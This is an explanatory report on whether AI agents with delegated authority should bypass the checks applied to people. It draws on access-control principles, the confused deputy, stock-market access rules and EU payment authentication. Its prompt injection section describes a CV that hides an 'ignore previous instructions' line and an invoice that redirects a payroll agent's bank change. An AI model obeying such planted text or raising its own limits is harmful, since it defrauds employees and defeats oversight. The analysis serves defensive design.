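# Should AI Agents with Delegated Authority Be Exempt from the Checks Applied to People?

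## What delegated authority is, and why it might excuse an agent from checks

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions through software tools with limited human supervision. An agent needs access to mailboxes, databases or accounts with money in them to be of much use in an organisation. Somebody who already has that access gives the agent part of it. The agent then has delegated authority, which is permission to act that a person or organisation has passed to someone or something else. This permission usually takes the form of a credential, which is a password, key or token that a system accepts as proof of who is asking or what they may do.

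People with this kind of access are usually checked or monitored when they use it. A payroll clerk may need a colleague's sign-off before changing a salary, and a database administrator's commands go into a log. Inspection here means any check, monitoring or logging that an actor faces despite already having permission. The dispute is over whether holding a person's authority should exempt an agent from inspection.

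### One request to a payroll system

Suppose a manager has connected an agent to her work accounts and given it a token for the company's payroll system. An employee emails to say he has changed banks. The agent reads the email and sends the payroll system a request to replace the account that receives his salary. The request is a few lines of text containing the operation, the employee's record number, the new account number, and the word "Bearer" followed by the token, which is a long string of characters.

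Authentication establishes who is making a request. The payroll server checks that the token is genuine and unexpired, then reads an identity from it. Whose identity that is depends on how the company set up the system. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), an internet standard for trading one token for another, describes two arrangements. Under impersonation, the agent gets the manager's rights within some limits, and the server cannot tell the agent (A) from the manager (B): "A is B within the context of the rights authorized by the token". Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the token can name both parties.

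Authorization determines whether the requester may take a particular action. The server compares the request with the token's scope, the set of resources and operations that a credential covers, and refuses if the scope doesn't cover it. Scopes tend to be broad. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, points out that a scope such as "email.send" doesn't specify the task or the recipient. Similarly, a scope called "payroll.write" would cover everyone's bank details, not only this employee's, and wouldn't show whether the employee really wrote the email.

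An audit log records who did what, when and on whose behalf, for later review. If the agent impersonates the manager, the log entry has her name on it, and an investigator six months later may be unable to tell whether she or the agent made the change.

The company can check this request at several points. When the manager asks for the token, the company can require a fresh login or shorten the token's life. Once the agent has decided on the change, the software that runs it can pause and show her a yes-or-no approval prompt. A gateway between the agent and the payroll system can block the request. The payroll system can hold the change until someone has phoned the employee. Afterwards, someone can read the log.

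Each of these checks is easy to skip, often without anyone deciding to. The manager might issue a token that lasts a year because renewing it is a nuisance, or might turn off the prompts. The agent might have a second route to the payroll system that bypasses the gateway. The rule about telephoning the employee might be enforced only on the web page that people use, while the programming interface that software uses accepts the change without a call.

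### Tokens, service accounts and what an agent adds

A token moves a check from the moment of use to an earlier time. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) describes how this works in OAuth, a widely used standard for issuing tokens. The software requests permission from the owner of the resource. If the owner agrees, the software exchanges that agreement for a token at an authorization server. From then on, it presents the token to the server that holds the data, which validates the token and responds.

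Only the first part of that sequence needs a person. In the payroll case, the manager typed her password once, perhaps with a code from her phone, and the payroll server doesn't need any information about how she proved her identity. Jones and Hardt consider this an advantage, because a server that accepts one kind of token doesn't have to support every way of logging in. In their sample reply from an authorization server, the token lasts 3,600 seconds. It is also a bearer token, which means that anyone who has it, including a thief with a copy, can use it exactly as the agent can, without proving control of a cryptographic key.

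The manager's own account is personal. She can answer a prompt on her phone or explain herself to an auditor, and she loses the account when she leaves the company. Software often has a service account instead, which no person uses. The program that copies payroll totals into the ledger every night would have one. Nobody is there at night to type a one-time code, so the program may use a fixed key. This is tolerable because the program does the same thing every night. Surapani and colleagues write that a conventional service account "runs a stable program against predefined resources".

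An agent receives a goal and works out the steps, and different steps need different permissions. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that has to prepare a report from approved records. It could process the records locally or send them to a hosted analysis service. Both options produce the report, but the second also gives the records to another party. Whoever approved the task may not have considered that choice.

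The agent also reads text that other people wrote, and what it reads affects what it does next. This is often intended, as with the employee's email about his new bank. Zhou and Zhang separate information that may guide a decision from information that may authorize one, though the agent receives both as text. The agent can properly use a staff directory to find the address of a recipient the user has already approved. But if a retrieved document contains an instruction to copy in somebody else, following it would be a new disclosure, which the document's author may have no standing to approve.

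### Least privilege and complete mediation

The vocabulary for judging such arrangements dates from about 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* listed eight design principles for systems that several people share. Two of them matter most for agents.

Least privilege is the principle that every program and user should hold only the permissions needed for the job. It limits the damage from an accident and shortens the list of suspects when something goes wrong. For the payroll agent, it would mean a token that works only for one employee's bank details and expires in ten minutes, instead of "payroll.write" for a year. But someone has to know in advance what the job needs. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST),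 Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask the public how to establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed".

Complete mediation is the principle that every access to a protected resource should be checked. Saltzer and Schroeder were suspicious of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. If someone's authority changes, they wrote, the system must update whatever it remembered. A token is very nearly a remembered result. If a manager moves to another department at noon and her agent's token runs until one o'clock, a server that looks only at the token will go on accepting it for an hour. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that in long chains of agents, withdrawing a permission mid-task has to interrupt the agents at work, which a check at the start can't do.

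Saltzer and Schroeder saw their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. In their view, a design that breaks one deserves careful review but may turn out to be fine. That leaves room for exemptions, provided somebody has reviewed the design.

### The confused deputy

Both principles assume that the system correctly identifies whose authority is behind a request. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a nearly true story about what happens when it doesn't. The story took place about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

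Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code, in a directory called SYSX. The engineers wanted statistics on how customers used the programming language, so they gave the compiler a licence to write to files in SYSX, where it stored the statistics. Customers could also name a file of their own to receive debugging output. The company's billing records were also in SYSX. One customer learned the name of the billing file and entered it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had a licence for the directory, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

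No check failed here. The compiler did have permission to write in SYSX, and the operating system verified as much. But the customer had no permission to touch the billing file, and got at it by borrowing the compiler's. As Hardy put it, the compiler "serves two masters", with some authority from each and no means of keeping them apart. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) writes the condition in symbols. Let R be the set of permitted pairs of actor and resource. A confused deputy occurs when an agent opens a resource for a user although

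(user, resource) ∉ R, while (agent, resource) ∈ R.

In the example there, an employee who isn't allowed to read the personnel database asks an agent to show everyone's salaries. The agent is allowed to read the database for its administrative work, and it shows the employee the salaries.

Hardy's colleagues first added a command that let the compiler state which of its two authorities it was using. That became unwieldy once some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred the capability, an unforgeable ticket that both identifies a file and entitles the holder to use it. The customer gives the compiler a ticket for the output file, and a customer without access to the billing file has no ticket for it to give. Nothing needs to be looked up when the compiler writes to the file, so "no authority checking mechanisms are executed", as Hardy put it.

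### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone plants instructions in text that a language model will process, so that the model acts on them as if they came from its user or developer. It works because the model receives instructions and data in a single prompt and enforces no boundary between the two.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. In the payroll company, the hidden line might be in a supplier's invoice and tell the agent to change the bank account on a particular employee's record. The supplier has no access to payroll, but the agent that opens the invoice does. The token is valid, the scope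 covers the change, and the log shows an ordinary update by the manager. The invoice plays the same role as the file name in Hardy's compiler example.

The problem is harder to fix in a language model than in the compiler, though. The compiler's programmers knew which write was for statistics and which was for the customer, and only lacked a way to express it. A language model has no reliable internal marker that separates the manager's words from the supplier's. David C therefore calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy", argues that there may never be a complete fix, and advises designers to limit what the model can do with safeguards outside it. Training can make the model better at ignoring planted instructions, but on this view some risk always remains.

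### Zero trust

Zero trust is a security approach that grants no access merely because of network location or an earlier successful login. The standard account, NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020), compares the older approach to an airport, where passengers go through one security checkpoint and are then trusted throughout the terminal. Company networks used to work like that, so an intruder who got past the edge could move around inside. Zero trust shrinks the trusted area by putting a checkpoint as close as possible to each resource.

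The NIST design divides the checkpoint into two components. A policy decision point determines whether to allow a request, using the organisation's rules and available information about the requester, the device and recent behaviour. A policy enforcement point sits in the path of the request and opens or closes the connection accordingly. If the manager's agent at the payroll company tried to change bank details at an hour when she never works, a gateway would hold the request while a separate service evaluated it. This division lets the company change its rules in one place, but the rules have no effect on a route without an enforcement point. Google and Cloudflare have since published designs that apply automatic checks to every action an agent takes.

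An agent's own judgement is separate from both components. Surapani and colleagues treat the model's choice of action as a proposal, which goes to the decision point as one more input.

People cite zero trust against exemptions, but it allows some reuse of an earlier check. NIST leaves it unclear how often access must be decided. It defines zero trust in terms of "per-request access decisions", yet under one of its basic tenets access is granted per session, and trust may have been evaluated only "sometime recently". Another tenet is to balance security with availability, usability and cost.

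### The case for exemption

The argument for exempting an agent is that a properly authorized agent has already satisfied the purpose of the checks, or that the checks do more harm than good. It rests on five grounds.

- The agent acts as its principal, the person or organisation whose authority it uses, and the company has already checked that principal. It hired the manager, gave her the role and verified her login, so checking her agent is checking her twice.
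- The grant was itself the check. Someone with the power to refuse decided that this agent may change bank details, and in a capability system like Hardy's holding the right ticket replaces any later test by design.
- Checks cost too much at machine speed. A delay that a clerk would never notice, repeated over thousands of calls, can use up the time the agent was supposed to save, and Surapani and colleagues list enforcement at the pace of agents as an unresolved problem.
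- People stop reading approval prompts. Somebody who has clicked yes forty times will click yes again, and *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) describes how an attacker can exploit this by creating conditions in which a person rubber-stamps an action that the agent has presented as urgent.
- Logging everything intrudes on the people served. A full record of the payroll agent's work would include the employee's email and his bank details, and NIST itself warns that inspecting and logging traffic carries privacy risks that may call for notice or consent.

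These grounds apply to different checks. Approver fatigue is a reason to drop approval prompts, but not logs. Privacy is a reason to record less, but it doesn't justify removing a gateway that refuses bad requests. Delay is an argument against slow checks, especially those that wait for a person. An agent could be excused from every check only on the grounds that it stands in for its principal or that granting it authority was itself the check. A company can accept one ground and reject the others, so exemption from one check and exemption from all of them need separate arguments.

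### The same checks, equivalent checks or stricter ones

People who reject exemption disagree about what should replace it. Suppose the payroll company requires a clerk who changes someone's bank details to provide a one-time code from the clerk's phone and get a colleague's approval.

One position is that the agent should face the same checks. NIST's vocabulary gives this some support, since its rules apply to "subjects", a word that covers people, applications and other non-human entities. The colleague's approval works for an agent too, but the one-time code doesn't, because an agent has no phone. If the company lets the agent get the code from the manager's inbox, the check is formally the same but no longer shows that a person is present.

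Another position is that agents should face different checks that serve the same purposes. In place of the code, the company might require a cryptographic key tied to the machine on which the agent runs, so that a stolen token is useless elsewhere. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) argues that agents should have a distinct identity and should not impersonate either users or deterministic services. If that is right, checks designed for people and checks designed for fixed programs may both fit agents badly. The risk is that the substitute will be weaker than the check it replaces. NIST noted in 2020 that a software agent may need only a simple key for a task that requires several proofs of identity from a human administrator, and that an attacker who can interact with the agent might trick it into acting for them.

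The third position is that agents need stricter checks than people do, because of prompt injection. David C recommends dropping a language model's privileges to those of any party whose information it processes, a rule that came out of an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, the manager's agent would lose its access to payroll when it opened the supplier's invoice, though the manager could open the same file and keep hers. No employer would impose this rule on a clerk, because a clerk can read a strange instruction in an invoice without carrying it out.

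People often cite evidence for one of these positions when arguing about another. For example, a one-time code proves nothing about an agent, which is a good objection to identical checks but not to a key that serves the same purpose as the code. Similarly, the success of prompt injection supports stricter treatment of agents that read text from outsiders. The case is weaker for an agent that reads only the company's own records, though it depends on who can write to those records.

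## Trading under a broker's name without checks, and the US rule that ended it

A version of this question came up in stock markets before AI agents existed. In the 2000s, some American brokers let customers' trading programs send orders to exchanges under the brokers' names without checking the orders first. In November 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, voted to ban the practice.

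### How a broker lent out its identifier

Only brokers can be members of a US stock exchange, so a hedge fund that wants to trade there has to go through one. Each member has a market participant identifier, a code the exchange uses to identify whose order it is receiving. The SEC's *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010), the proposal that led to the ban, describes two ways a broker can lend its identifier to a customer. With direct market access, the customer's orders pass through the broker's computers before reaching the exchange. With sponsored access, they go straight to the exchange. If nobody screened the orders before they arrived, traders called the arrangement "naked" or "unfiltered" access.

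The broker's identifier worked much like the payroll manager's token when her agent impersonates her. The exchange saw the broker's identifier on each order, and the broker was legally responsible for every trade made under it, including trades it didn't know about. The SEC asked the public whether each sponsored customer should have a separate identifier, a question similar to the current one about whether agents should have their own identities.

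The SEC cited estimates that naked access accounted for 38 percent of daily US share trading, and sponsored access of all kinds for 50 percent. Spicer reported the first figure for Reuters in December 2009, in *"Naked access" now 38 pct of U.S. trading*, and added that the share had been 9 percent in 2005. All three figures came from one consultancy, Aite Group. A Nasdaq executive had put sponsored access at around 15 percent of that exchange's volume, so the true extent is uncertain, but the practice clearly wasn't marginal.

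### Why firms defended it

The main attraction was speed. A program that spots a price difference between two exchanges profits only if its order arrives before anyone else's. *Land of Sponsored Access*, an article by Lee, the Aite analyst behind the estimates, reports that ordinary direct market access took four to eight milliseconds, sponsored access with checks 550 to 750 microseconds (millionths of a second), and naked access 250 to 350 microseconds.

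Defenders argued that other checks made the broker's check on orders redundant. The broker investigated each customer before lending out its identifier, and the customer typically ran its own risk software within limits set by the broker. The exchange could also monitor trading, and the broker received copies of completed trades. Defenders also argued that the practice helped competition, because pooling orders under one identifier helped smaller firms earn the volume discounts that large brokers already got.

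The SEC answered partly with a calculation. If a program that could place 1,000 orders a second malfunctioned and kept ordering 300 shares at $20 a share, and nobody noticed for two minutes, it would enter 120,000 orders worth $720 million. A copy of each completed trade would reach the broker too late to prevent this.

There had also been accidents. Clark's *Controlling risk in a lightning-speed trading environment*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, reports that a US trading firm became insolvent in 16 seconds in 2003 after an employee who had nothing to do with algorithms switched one on. The firm took 47 minutes to realise it was insolvent. In 2009 the brokerage Southwest Securities announced a $6.3 million quarterly loss after another broker trading through it went far beyond its credit limit. The exchange had sent alerts during the day, but Southwest didn't respond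 in time and the trading continued until the close.

However, these accidents weren't clearly cases of naked access. In one of the SEC's examples, a trader at the Japanese firm Mizuho meant to sell one share at 610,000 yen but mistyped the order and offered 610,000 shares at one yen. The evidence supported checking everybody's orders at least as well as it supported banning one kind of customer access, so the SEC wrote its rule to require such checks.

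### What Rule 15c3-5 requires

The SEC (2010) announced on 3 November that it had adopted Rule 15c3-5 unanimously. The law firm summary WilmerHale's *A Return to Modesty* (2010) goes through the final text. The rule covers a broker's own trading as well as its customers', and it makes no difference whether a person or a program wrote the order. Before an order reaches the exchange, the broker's systems must automatically reject it if:

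- it would take the customer, or the broker itself, over a credit or capital limit set in advance;
- its price or size is outside reasonable bounds, or it appears to duplicate another order;
- it breaks a regulation that applies before entry, such as a halt in trading;
- it is for a security that the broker or customer isn't allowed to trade.

The first of these is a limit on total exposure, which the broker must set for each customer after looking into the customer's finances and trading patterns. The broker must count orders toward the limit when they are entered, whether or not they result in trades. It must also restrict its trading systems to people and accounts it has approved, and its surveillance staff must receive immediate reports of completed trades. The rule therefore requires both checks beforehand and records afterwards.

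These controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". An outside company may build or maintain the software, but it must be independent of the customer, and only the broker may decide to change the settings. The SEC set this requirement in response to firms that relied on the customer's own controls. Schapiro (2010), then chair of the SEC, referred in *Opening Statement at the SEC Open Meeting* to the dangers that arise when a customer "is allowed to police itself". An AI agent would be policing itself in the same way if its spending limit were stored in a file it could edit.

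At least once a year the broker must review whether its controls work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. A named person therefore vouches for automatic checks that run faster than any person could do them.

### The objections and the exceptions

The SEC received 47 comment letters. Few of the known objections were to ending naked access itself. SIFMA (2010), a trade association for securities firms, supported the principle of controls before and after a trade. STANY, the Security Traders Association of New York, backed a ban but complained that the rule went much further. The Trade's *SEC's 'naked' access ban risks reduced liquidity* reported that the exchange operator BATS and others warned that the proposal might make shares harder to buy and sell unless the SEC amended it.

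The SEC kept the rule's broad scope and extended it to some private trading venues that admit customers who aren't brokers. But it made exceptions, two of which are relevant to whether an earlier check can make a later one unnecessary.

The first concerns brokers that forward orders from one exchange to another that has a better price. Those orders have just passed a broker's checks, so the SEC excused the forwarding broker from most of the rule. That broker must still reject duplicates and orders with an unreasonable price or size, since forwarding could introduce new errors of that kind.

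The second exception applies when the customer is also a registered broker. The two firms may agree in writing that the customer will run some of the regulatory checks, if it is closer to the ultimate investor and can do them better. The first broker remains responsible, and it can't hand over any of the financial limits.

The SEC also made a concession on how to count exposure. Lee had warned that checks could wrongly block strategies that place many orders and cancel most of them. Under the final rule, a broker may, in appropriate cases, use a risk model to count unexecuted orders at less than their full value.

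Brokers had to comply with most of the rule from 14 July 2011. The SEC (2011) gave them until 30 November to build and test the limits on total exposure.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. It was trading under its own identifier with its own software, and the rule was already in force, so its failure wasn't a case of naked access. The case is useful because it involved a fully authorized program that went wrong after its instructions had passed the earlier checks. The details come from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

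Knight's order router, SMARS, received "parent" orders from other parts of the firm's system and sent out one or more "child" orders to fill each one. The New York Stock Exchange was about to start a programme for retail investors' orders, and Knight wrote new router code so that its customers could take part. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left its code on the servers. The firm intended to delete that code when it installed the new code.

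Power Peg originally used a counter to add up the shares traded for each parent order, and stopped sending child orders once the parent was filled. In 2005 Knight disconnected this safeguard by moving the counter to an earlier point in the router's code, and didn't retest Power Peg afterwards.

Knight began installing the new code on eight servers on 27 July 2012, a few at a time, and a technician missed one. No second technician reviewed the work, and Knight had no written procedure that called for a review.

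At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system started sending staff emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, staff didn't generally read them as they came in, and nobody acted on them.

When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending child orders for parent orders that had already been filled. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that they were filled, but the router never received that information. In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million executions in 154 stocks, for over 397 million shares. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, in 80 stocks, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own, in 74 others.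 It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

Knight's staff tried to find the fault while the system was still trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

The SEC found breaches of nearly every part of the rule:

| Requirement | What the SEC found at Knight |
|---|---|
| Reject erroneous and duplicate orders | Controls existed upstream, but nothing adequate checked orders as they left the router. A price cap didn't apply to orders received before the market opened. |
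| Reject orders over a capital limit | The account where the unwanted shares built up had a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop orders. |
| Maintain and document a system of controls | The router team had no written procedures for installing code, staff had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, and the written description of controls was incomplete. |
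| Review the controls regularly | The reviews didn't consider that the router might malfunction. |
| Annual certification | The chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply, not that its controls did comply. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error. |

Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

Senior staff saw the position growing when the market opened, but their monitoring tool relied on people to notice problems. It didn't display the limits, lagged when volume was high, and wasn't connected to the part of the system that sent orders. In the previous section's terms, Knight had monitoring but no enforcement point. The SEC also thought that a simple double-check of the installation could have averted the event, so better limits on orders weren't the only possible remedy.

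### Why each order can pass while the total ruins the firm

Knight's executions averaged about 100 shares each, an unremarkable size, so this kind of failure is hard to catch by checking one order at a time.

Suppose a firm with $5 million of capital rejects any single order above $10,000. A faulty program starts buying 200 shares at $20, the current market price, 50 times a second. Each order is worth $4,000, so it passes the check. The firm is committing $200,000 a second, or $12 million after a minute and $540 million after 45 minutes. A one percent fall in the price would then cost it $5.4 million, more than all its capital.

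Now add a running total. If vₙ is the value of the nth order, the firm accepts it only when both conditions hold:

vₙ ≤ $10,000 and v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ ≤ $2,000,000.

The first 500 orders bring the total to exactly $2 million, and the system rejects order 501 about ten seconds after the fault began. This check works without identifying the fault in the program. The single-order limit is still useful, because without it one mistyped order could use up the whole $2 million.

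How well a limit works depends on what the firm counts toward it. If the firm counts only completed trades, and reports of those arrive three seconds late, another $600,000 of orders gets through before the limit takes effect. The SEC therefore wanted brokers to count orders as they are entered. Subtracting sales from purchases can also hide a problem. Knight's unwanted positions came to only $350 million counted that way, but $6.65 billion when the two sides were added together. If the full $6.65 billion had built up at an even pace in the $2 million account, it would have passed the account's limit within the first second.

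The same approach applies to the payroll agent. If planted instructions lead it to change the bank details of 300 employees, each request will have a valid token and the right format. A limit of five changes a day would let the first five through and block the rest. It would also block a legitimate update to everyone's details, so someone has to choose the limit and be available to raise it.

Setting numerical limits has been difficult in finance too. Bashur and Eckert (2021), in *10 Years On, SEC's Market Access Rule Still Lacks Clarity*, counted about $80 million in fines over the rule's first decade and complained that firms had to piece together its meaning from enforcement cases. *Market Access Rule*, part of a 2026 report by FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, still reports that some firms lack reasonable order limits or capital and credit thresholds.

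### What the checks cost

The SEC expected the rule to add 200 to 500 microseconds to each order previously sent through naked access. Lee put the time for the checks themselves at about 125 microseconds in total, or five to ten each. The SEC estimated that the 1,295 affected brokers would together spend about $100 million to set up their controls and about the same each year to run them.

Chakrabarty, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Unfiltered market access and liquidity*, studied the last stage of the rule, the credit and capital limits that brokers had to apply from November 2011. They found that the checks slowed orders enough to drive some strategies that depended on speed out of the market. But trading became cheaper for other investors, contrary to the warning from BATS. Firms that post prices for others to trade at had more time to update them when news arrived, so faster traders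 had fewer chances to profit from outdated prices.

This is good evidence that checking every order didn't damage the stock market. It is weaker evidence about agents, because the benefit came from slowing down a race in which one trader's gain was often another's loss. A company wouldn't get that benefit from delaying its own payroll agent. But a delay of a few hundred microseconds would hardly be noticeable in most office work, so machine speed is a weak argument against checks this simple.

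### Where the comparison with agents is weak

Checks on orders can be that quick because a stock order has a fixed format. It specifies a security, a quantity and usually a price, which a program can compare with the current market price. Most of an agent's actions have no such format. A program can't compare two numbers to tell whether an email to a supplier reveals something confidential. A check that has to interpret the text will be slower and make more mistakes.

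A running total also needs a unit. A company can count the records an agent reads or the messages it sends, but one record may be far more sensitive than a thousand others. A total also misses harm that comes from a combination of actions. It may be fine for an agent to read the salary file or to email an outside accountant, but not to do one after the other. Preventing this kind of harm requires checks that take account of what the agent has already accessed.

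Market mistakes are also easier to reverse than some mistakes by AI agents. Exchanges can cancel clearly erroneous trades, and Nasdaq granted about 4,000 requests to do so in 2008. Nobody can recall a confidential file once an outsider has read it, so for some actions a limit that allows even the first few through is too loose. The comparison with trading is closest for agents that spend money, because a system can check and add up the payment amounts.

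## Payments that skip authentication under a standing mandate

European law exempts some delegated payments from a check that people have to pass. Someone who buys a phone online usually has to prove their identity to their bank before the payment goes through. When a phone company charges that person's card every month, the customer doesn't have to repeat the check, because they passed it when they agreed to the charges.

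### Strong customer authentication

The check is strong customer authentication (SCA), required by the European Union's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), *Directive (EU) 2015/2366 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2015). Article 97 requires payment service providers, such as banks and card issuers, to apply SCA when a payer logs in to a payment account online, initiates an electronic payment, or takes any other remote action that may carry a risk of fraud.

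SCA requires at least two independent proofs of identity from different categories: knowledge (such as a password), possession (such as a phone) and inherence (such as a fingerprint). For an online payment, the proof must also be tied to a specific amount and payee, so a code for a €30 payment to a bookshop cannot be used to send €300 to somebody else.

Skipping SCA removes an effective protection against fraud. The European Commission's evaluation of PSD2 found SCA "highly successful in reducing fraud", according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the agreed text of a law that will take over these rules.

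PSD2's technical standards let banks waive SCA for some payments, including online payments that a bank's fraud monitoring rates as low-risk. A payment under a mandate doesn't need a waiver, because Article 97 covers payments that the payer initiates, and the merchant initiates this one.

### What the mandate must cover

A mandate is the customer's permission for a merchant to take payments later, and the industry calls the resulting charges merchant-initiated transactions. Direct debits fit this description easily. Cards are less obvious, because paying by card normally involves some action by the cardholder. The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency that works on common standards for bank supervision, publishes answers to questions like this. According to the EBA's *Applicability of SCA to 'card payments initiated by the payee only'*, a card payment counts as merchant-initiated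 if:

- the customer has given the merchant a mandate to initiate one or more payments with a particular payment instrument;
- the mandate rests on an agreement between the customer and that merchant for goods or services;
- no specific action by the customer has to trigger each payment;
- the customer went through SCA when setting up the mandate, if this happened remotely.

The EBA's answer *Payee-initiated transactions with irregular period or variable amount* accepts standing agreements for later charges, but only if the merchant has a mandate to take the money. Permission given to the customer's own bank instead of the merchant doesn't count, according to the EBA's *Subsequent instances of a recurring card payment transaction*. The EBA's *Consumer mandate under Merchant Initiated Transactions* allows a customer booking a hotel through a travel site to give the mandate to the site, provided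 that the mandate names the hotel, the site has a contract to act for the hotel, and the customer knows this.

These answers aren't binding. A Commission department wrote most of them as unofficial opinions, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the directive definitively.

The party that asked the first question argued that a customer may be asleep when a charge falls due and so can't authenticate it. That argument works for a bill that arrives overnight but not for a customer sitting at the screen, and the same party accepted that clicking "buy" with a stored card still requires SCA. It also described fraud on these payments as minimal, but gave no figures.

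### A phone bill that varies from month to month

Suppose Marta signs up online for a phone plan that costs €20 a month, plus whatever she spends on roaming and films. She authorizes the phone company to charge her card for the total each month, and approves this in her bank's app with her fingerprint. Her phone serves as the possession factor and her fingerprint as the inherence factor.

The company charges her €20 in May and €27 in June without her doing anything. Ordering a film adds to the bill but doesn't trigger the payment, which happens at the start of the next month anyway. If she buys a new handset on the website with the same card, her click triggers the payment, so she has to authenticate again.

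On 1 July the company charges her €140. Her mandate covers the charge, but Article 76 of the European Union's directive may still entitle her to a refund. She meets the first condition, because the mandate did not state the exact amount. The charge must also be more than she could reasonably have expected, given her past spending, her contract with the bank and the circumstances. She has a good case if she used the phone as usual, but not if she spent two weeks roaming.

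Marta has eight weeks from the date of the debit, until 26 August, to ask her bank for a refund. The bank then has ten business days to refund the full amount or justify a refusal, under the article reproduced in Better Regulation's *Requests for refunds for payment transactions initiated by or through a payee*. A refund doesn't settle whether she owes the phone company €140.

If a thief charges Marta's card, the payment is unauthorised and stronger rules apply. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Payment services* (2026) describes a Polish bank customer who entered her login details on a fake website and lost about €700. The court ruled that a bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, even if it thinks the customer was grossly negligent. The bank can then try to recover the money from the customer, but it has to prove the negligence. It can withhold the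 immediate refund only if it reasonably suspects the customer of fraud and reports that suspicion to the authorities.

PSD2 also determines who bears the loss when a bank skips the check. Under Article 74 of the EU directive, a payer whose bank doesn't require SCA bears no loss unless the payer acted fraudulently. A merchant or merchant's bank that fails to accept SCA must compensate the payer's bank. The article doesn't mention mandates, and the party that submitted the first question to the EBA assumed that a customer might still owe up to €50 in some circumstances. On either reading, businesses, not Marta, bear most of the loss from fraud.

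### The new Payment Services Regulation

The Council adopted its position on the new Payment Services Regulation on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to none (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). A European Parliament committee approved the text on 1 December, and The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) gives 14 December as the date for the final vote. The Regulation isn't law yet. Most of it would apply 21 months after it enters into force, in autumn 2028 at the earliest.

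The agreed text still requires strong customer authentication (SCA) when the customer sets up a mandate, but not for later charges. The Council of the EU complains of "abusive reliance" on the merchant-initiated category by businesses that want to avoid SCA, so the Regulation is to define the category clearly.

It also gives merchant-initiated payments the same consumer protections as direct debits, apart from the unconditional refund. A customer can reclaim a direct debit under the European scheme within eight weeks without giving a reason, but Marta has to show that her card charge was unexpectedly high to get a refund. Her bank's contract may exclude that refund if she had details of the payment at least four weeks before it was due.

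However, direct debits can have a weaker check at the start. PayTechLaw's *EBA clarification* quotes an EBA answer saying that setting up a direct debit mandate requires SCA only if a payment provider is involved. Someone who gives the mandate directly to a gym may never go through SCA. The unconditional refund partly makes up for this.

The Regulation adds a similar arrangement for recurring bank transfers. The customer agrees with the merchant on how much to pay and how often, then instructs the bank to send money whenever the merchant requests it under that agreement.

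| Payment | SCA at set-up | SCA for each charge | Refund of an authorised charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card charge under a mandate | Yes, if set up remotely | No | Within eight weeks, if the amount was left open and is unexpectedly high |
| Direct debit | Only if a payment provider is involved | No | Within eight weeks, for any reason |
| Recurring transfer under the new Regulation | Yes | No | Same terms as for a card charge under a mandate |

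All of these payments are still monitored for fraud. The payer's bank must screen a payment before sending it, and the merchant's bank must screen it before releasing the money. If either bank fails to do so and the payment is fraudulent, the payer gets a full refund. An instant transfer in euros must arrive within ten seconds, so the Regulation lets the bank decide from its monitoring and other information it holds, without contacting the customer first.

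Customers will also be able to cap their spending per payment or per period. The Portugal Brief explains that a higher cap requested by app or phone takes effect only after four hours by default, so that a fraudster who talks someone into raising it can't empty the account at once. The customer can switch off this delay, but that change takes effect only after the same wait. The same design would stop an AI agent from raising its own spending limit and using it immediately.

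### Who initiates a purchase by an AI agent?

The EBA's answers address questions from 2018 and 2019 and don't mention AI agents, but their conditions can be applied to an agent.

Suppose Marta gives an agent her card details and tells it to buy running shoes for less than €120. The agent picks a shop and places the order while she is at work. The payment isn't merchant-initiated, because Marta gave her permission only to the agent, which doesn't work for the shop, and never gave the shop a mandate. If the agent's order counts as her own action, she has initiated the payment and SCA applies. If it doesn't, the shop still has no mandate, and it is unclear who initiated the payment. The first reading seems more natural, and it means an agent can't complete an ordinary card purchase alone unless the bank has another ground for waiving SCA.

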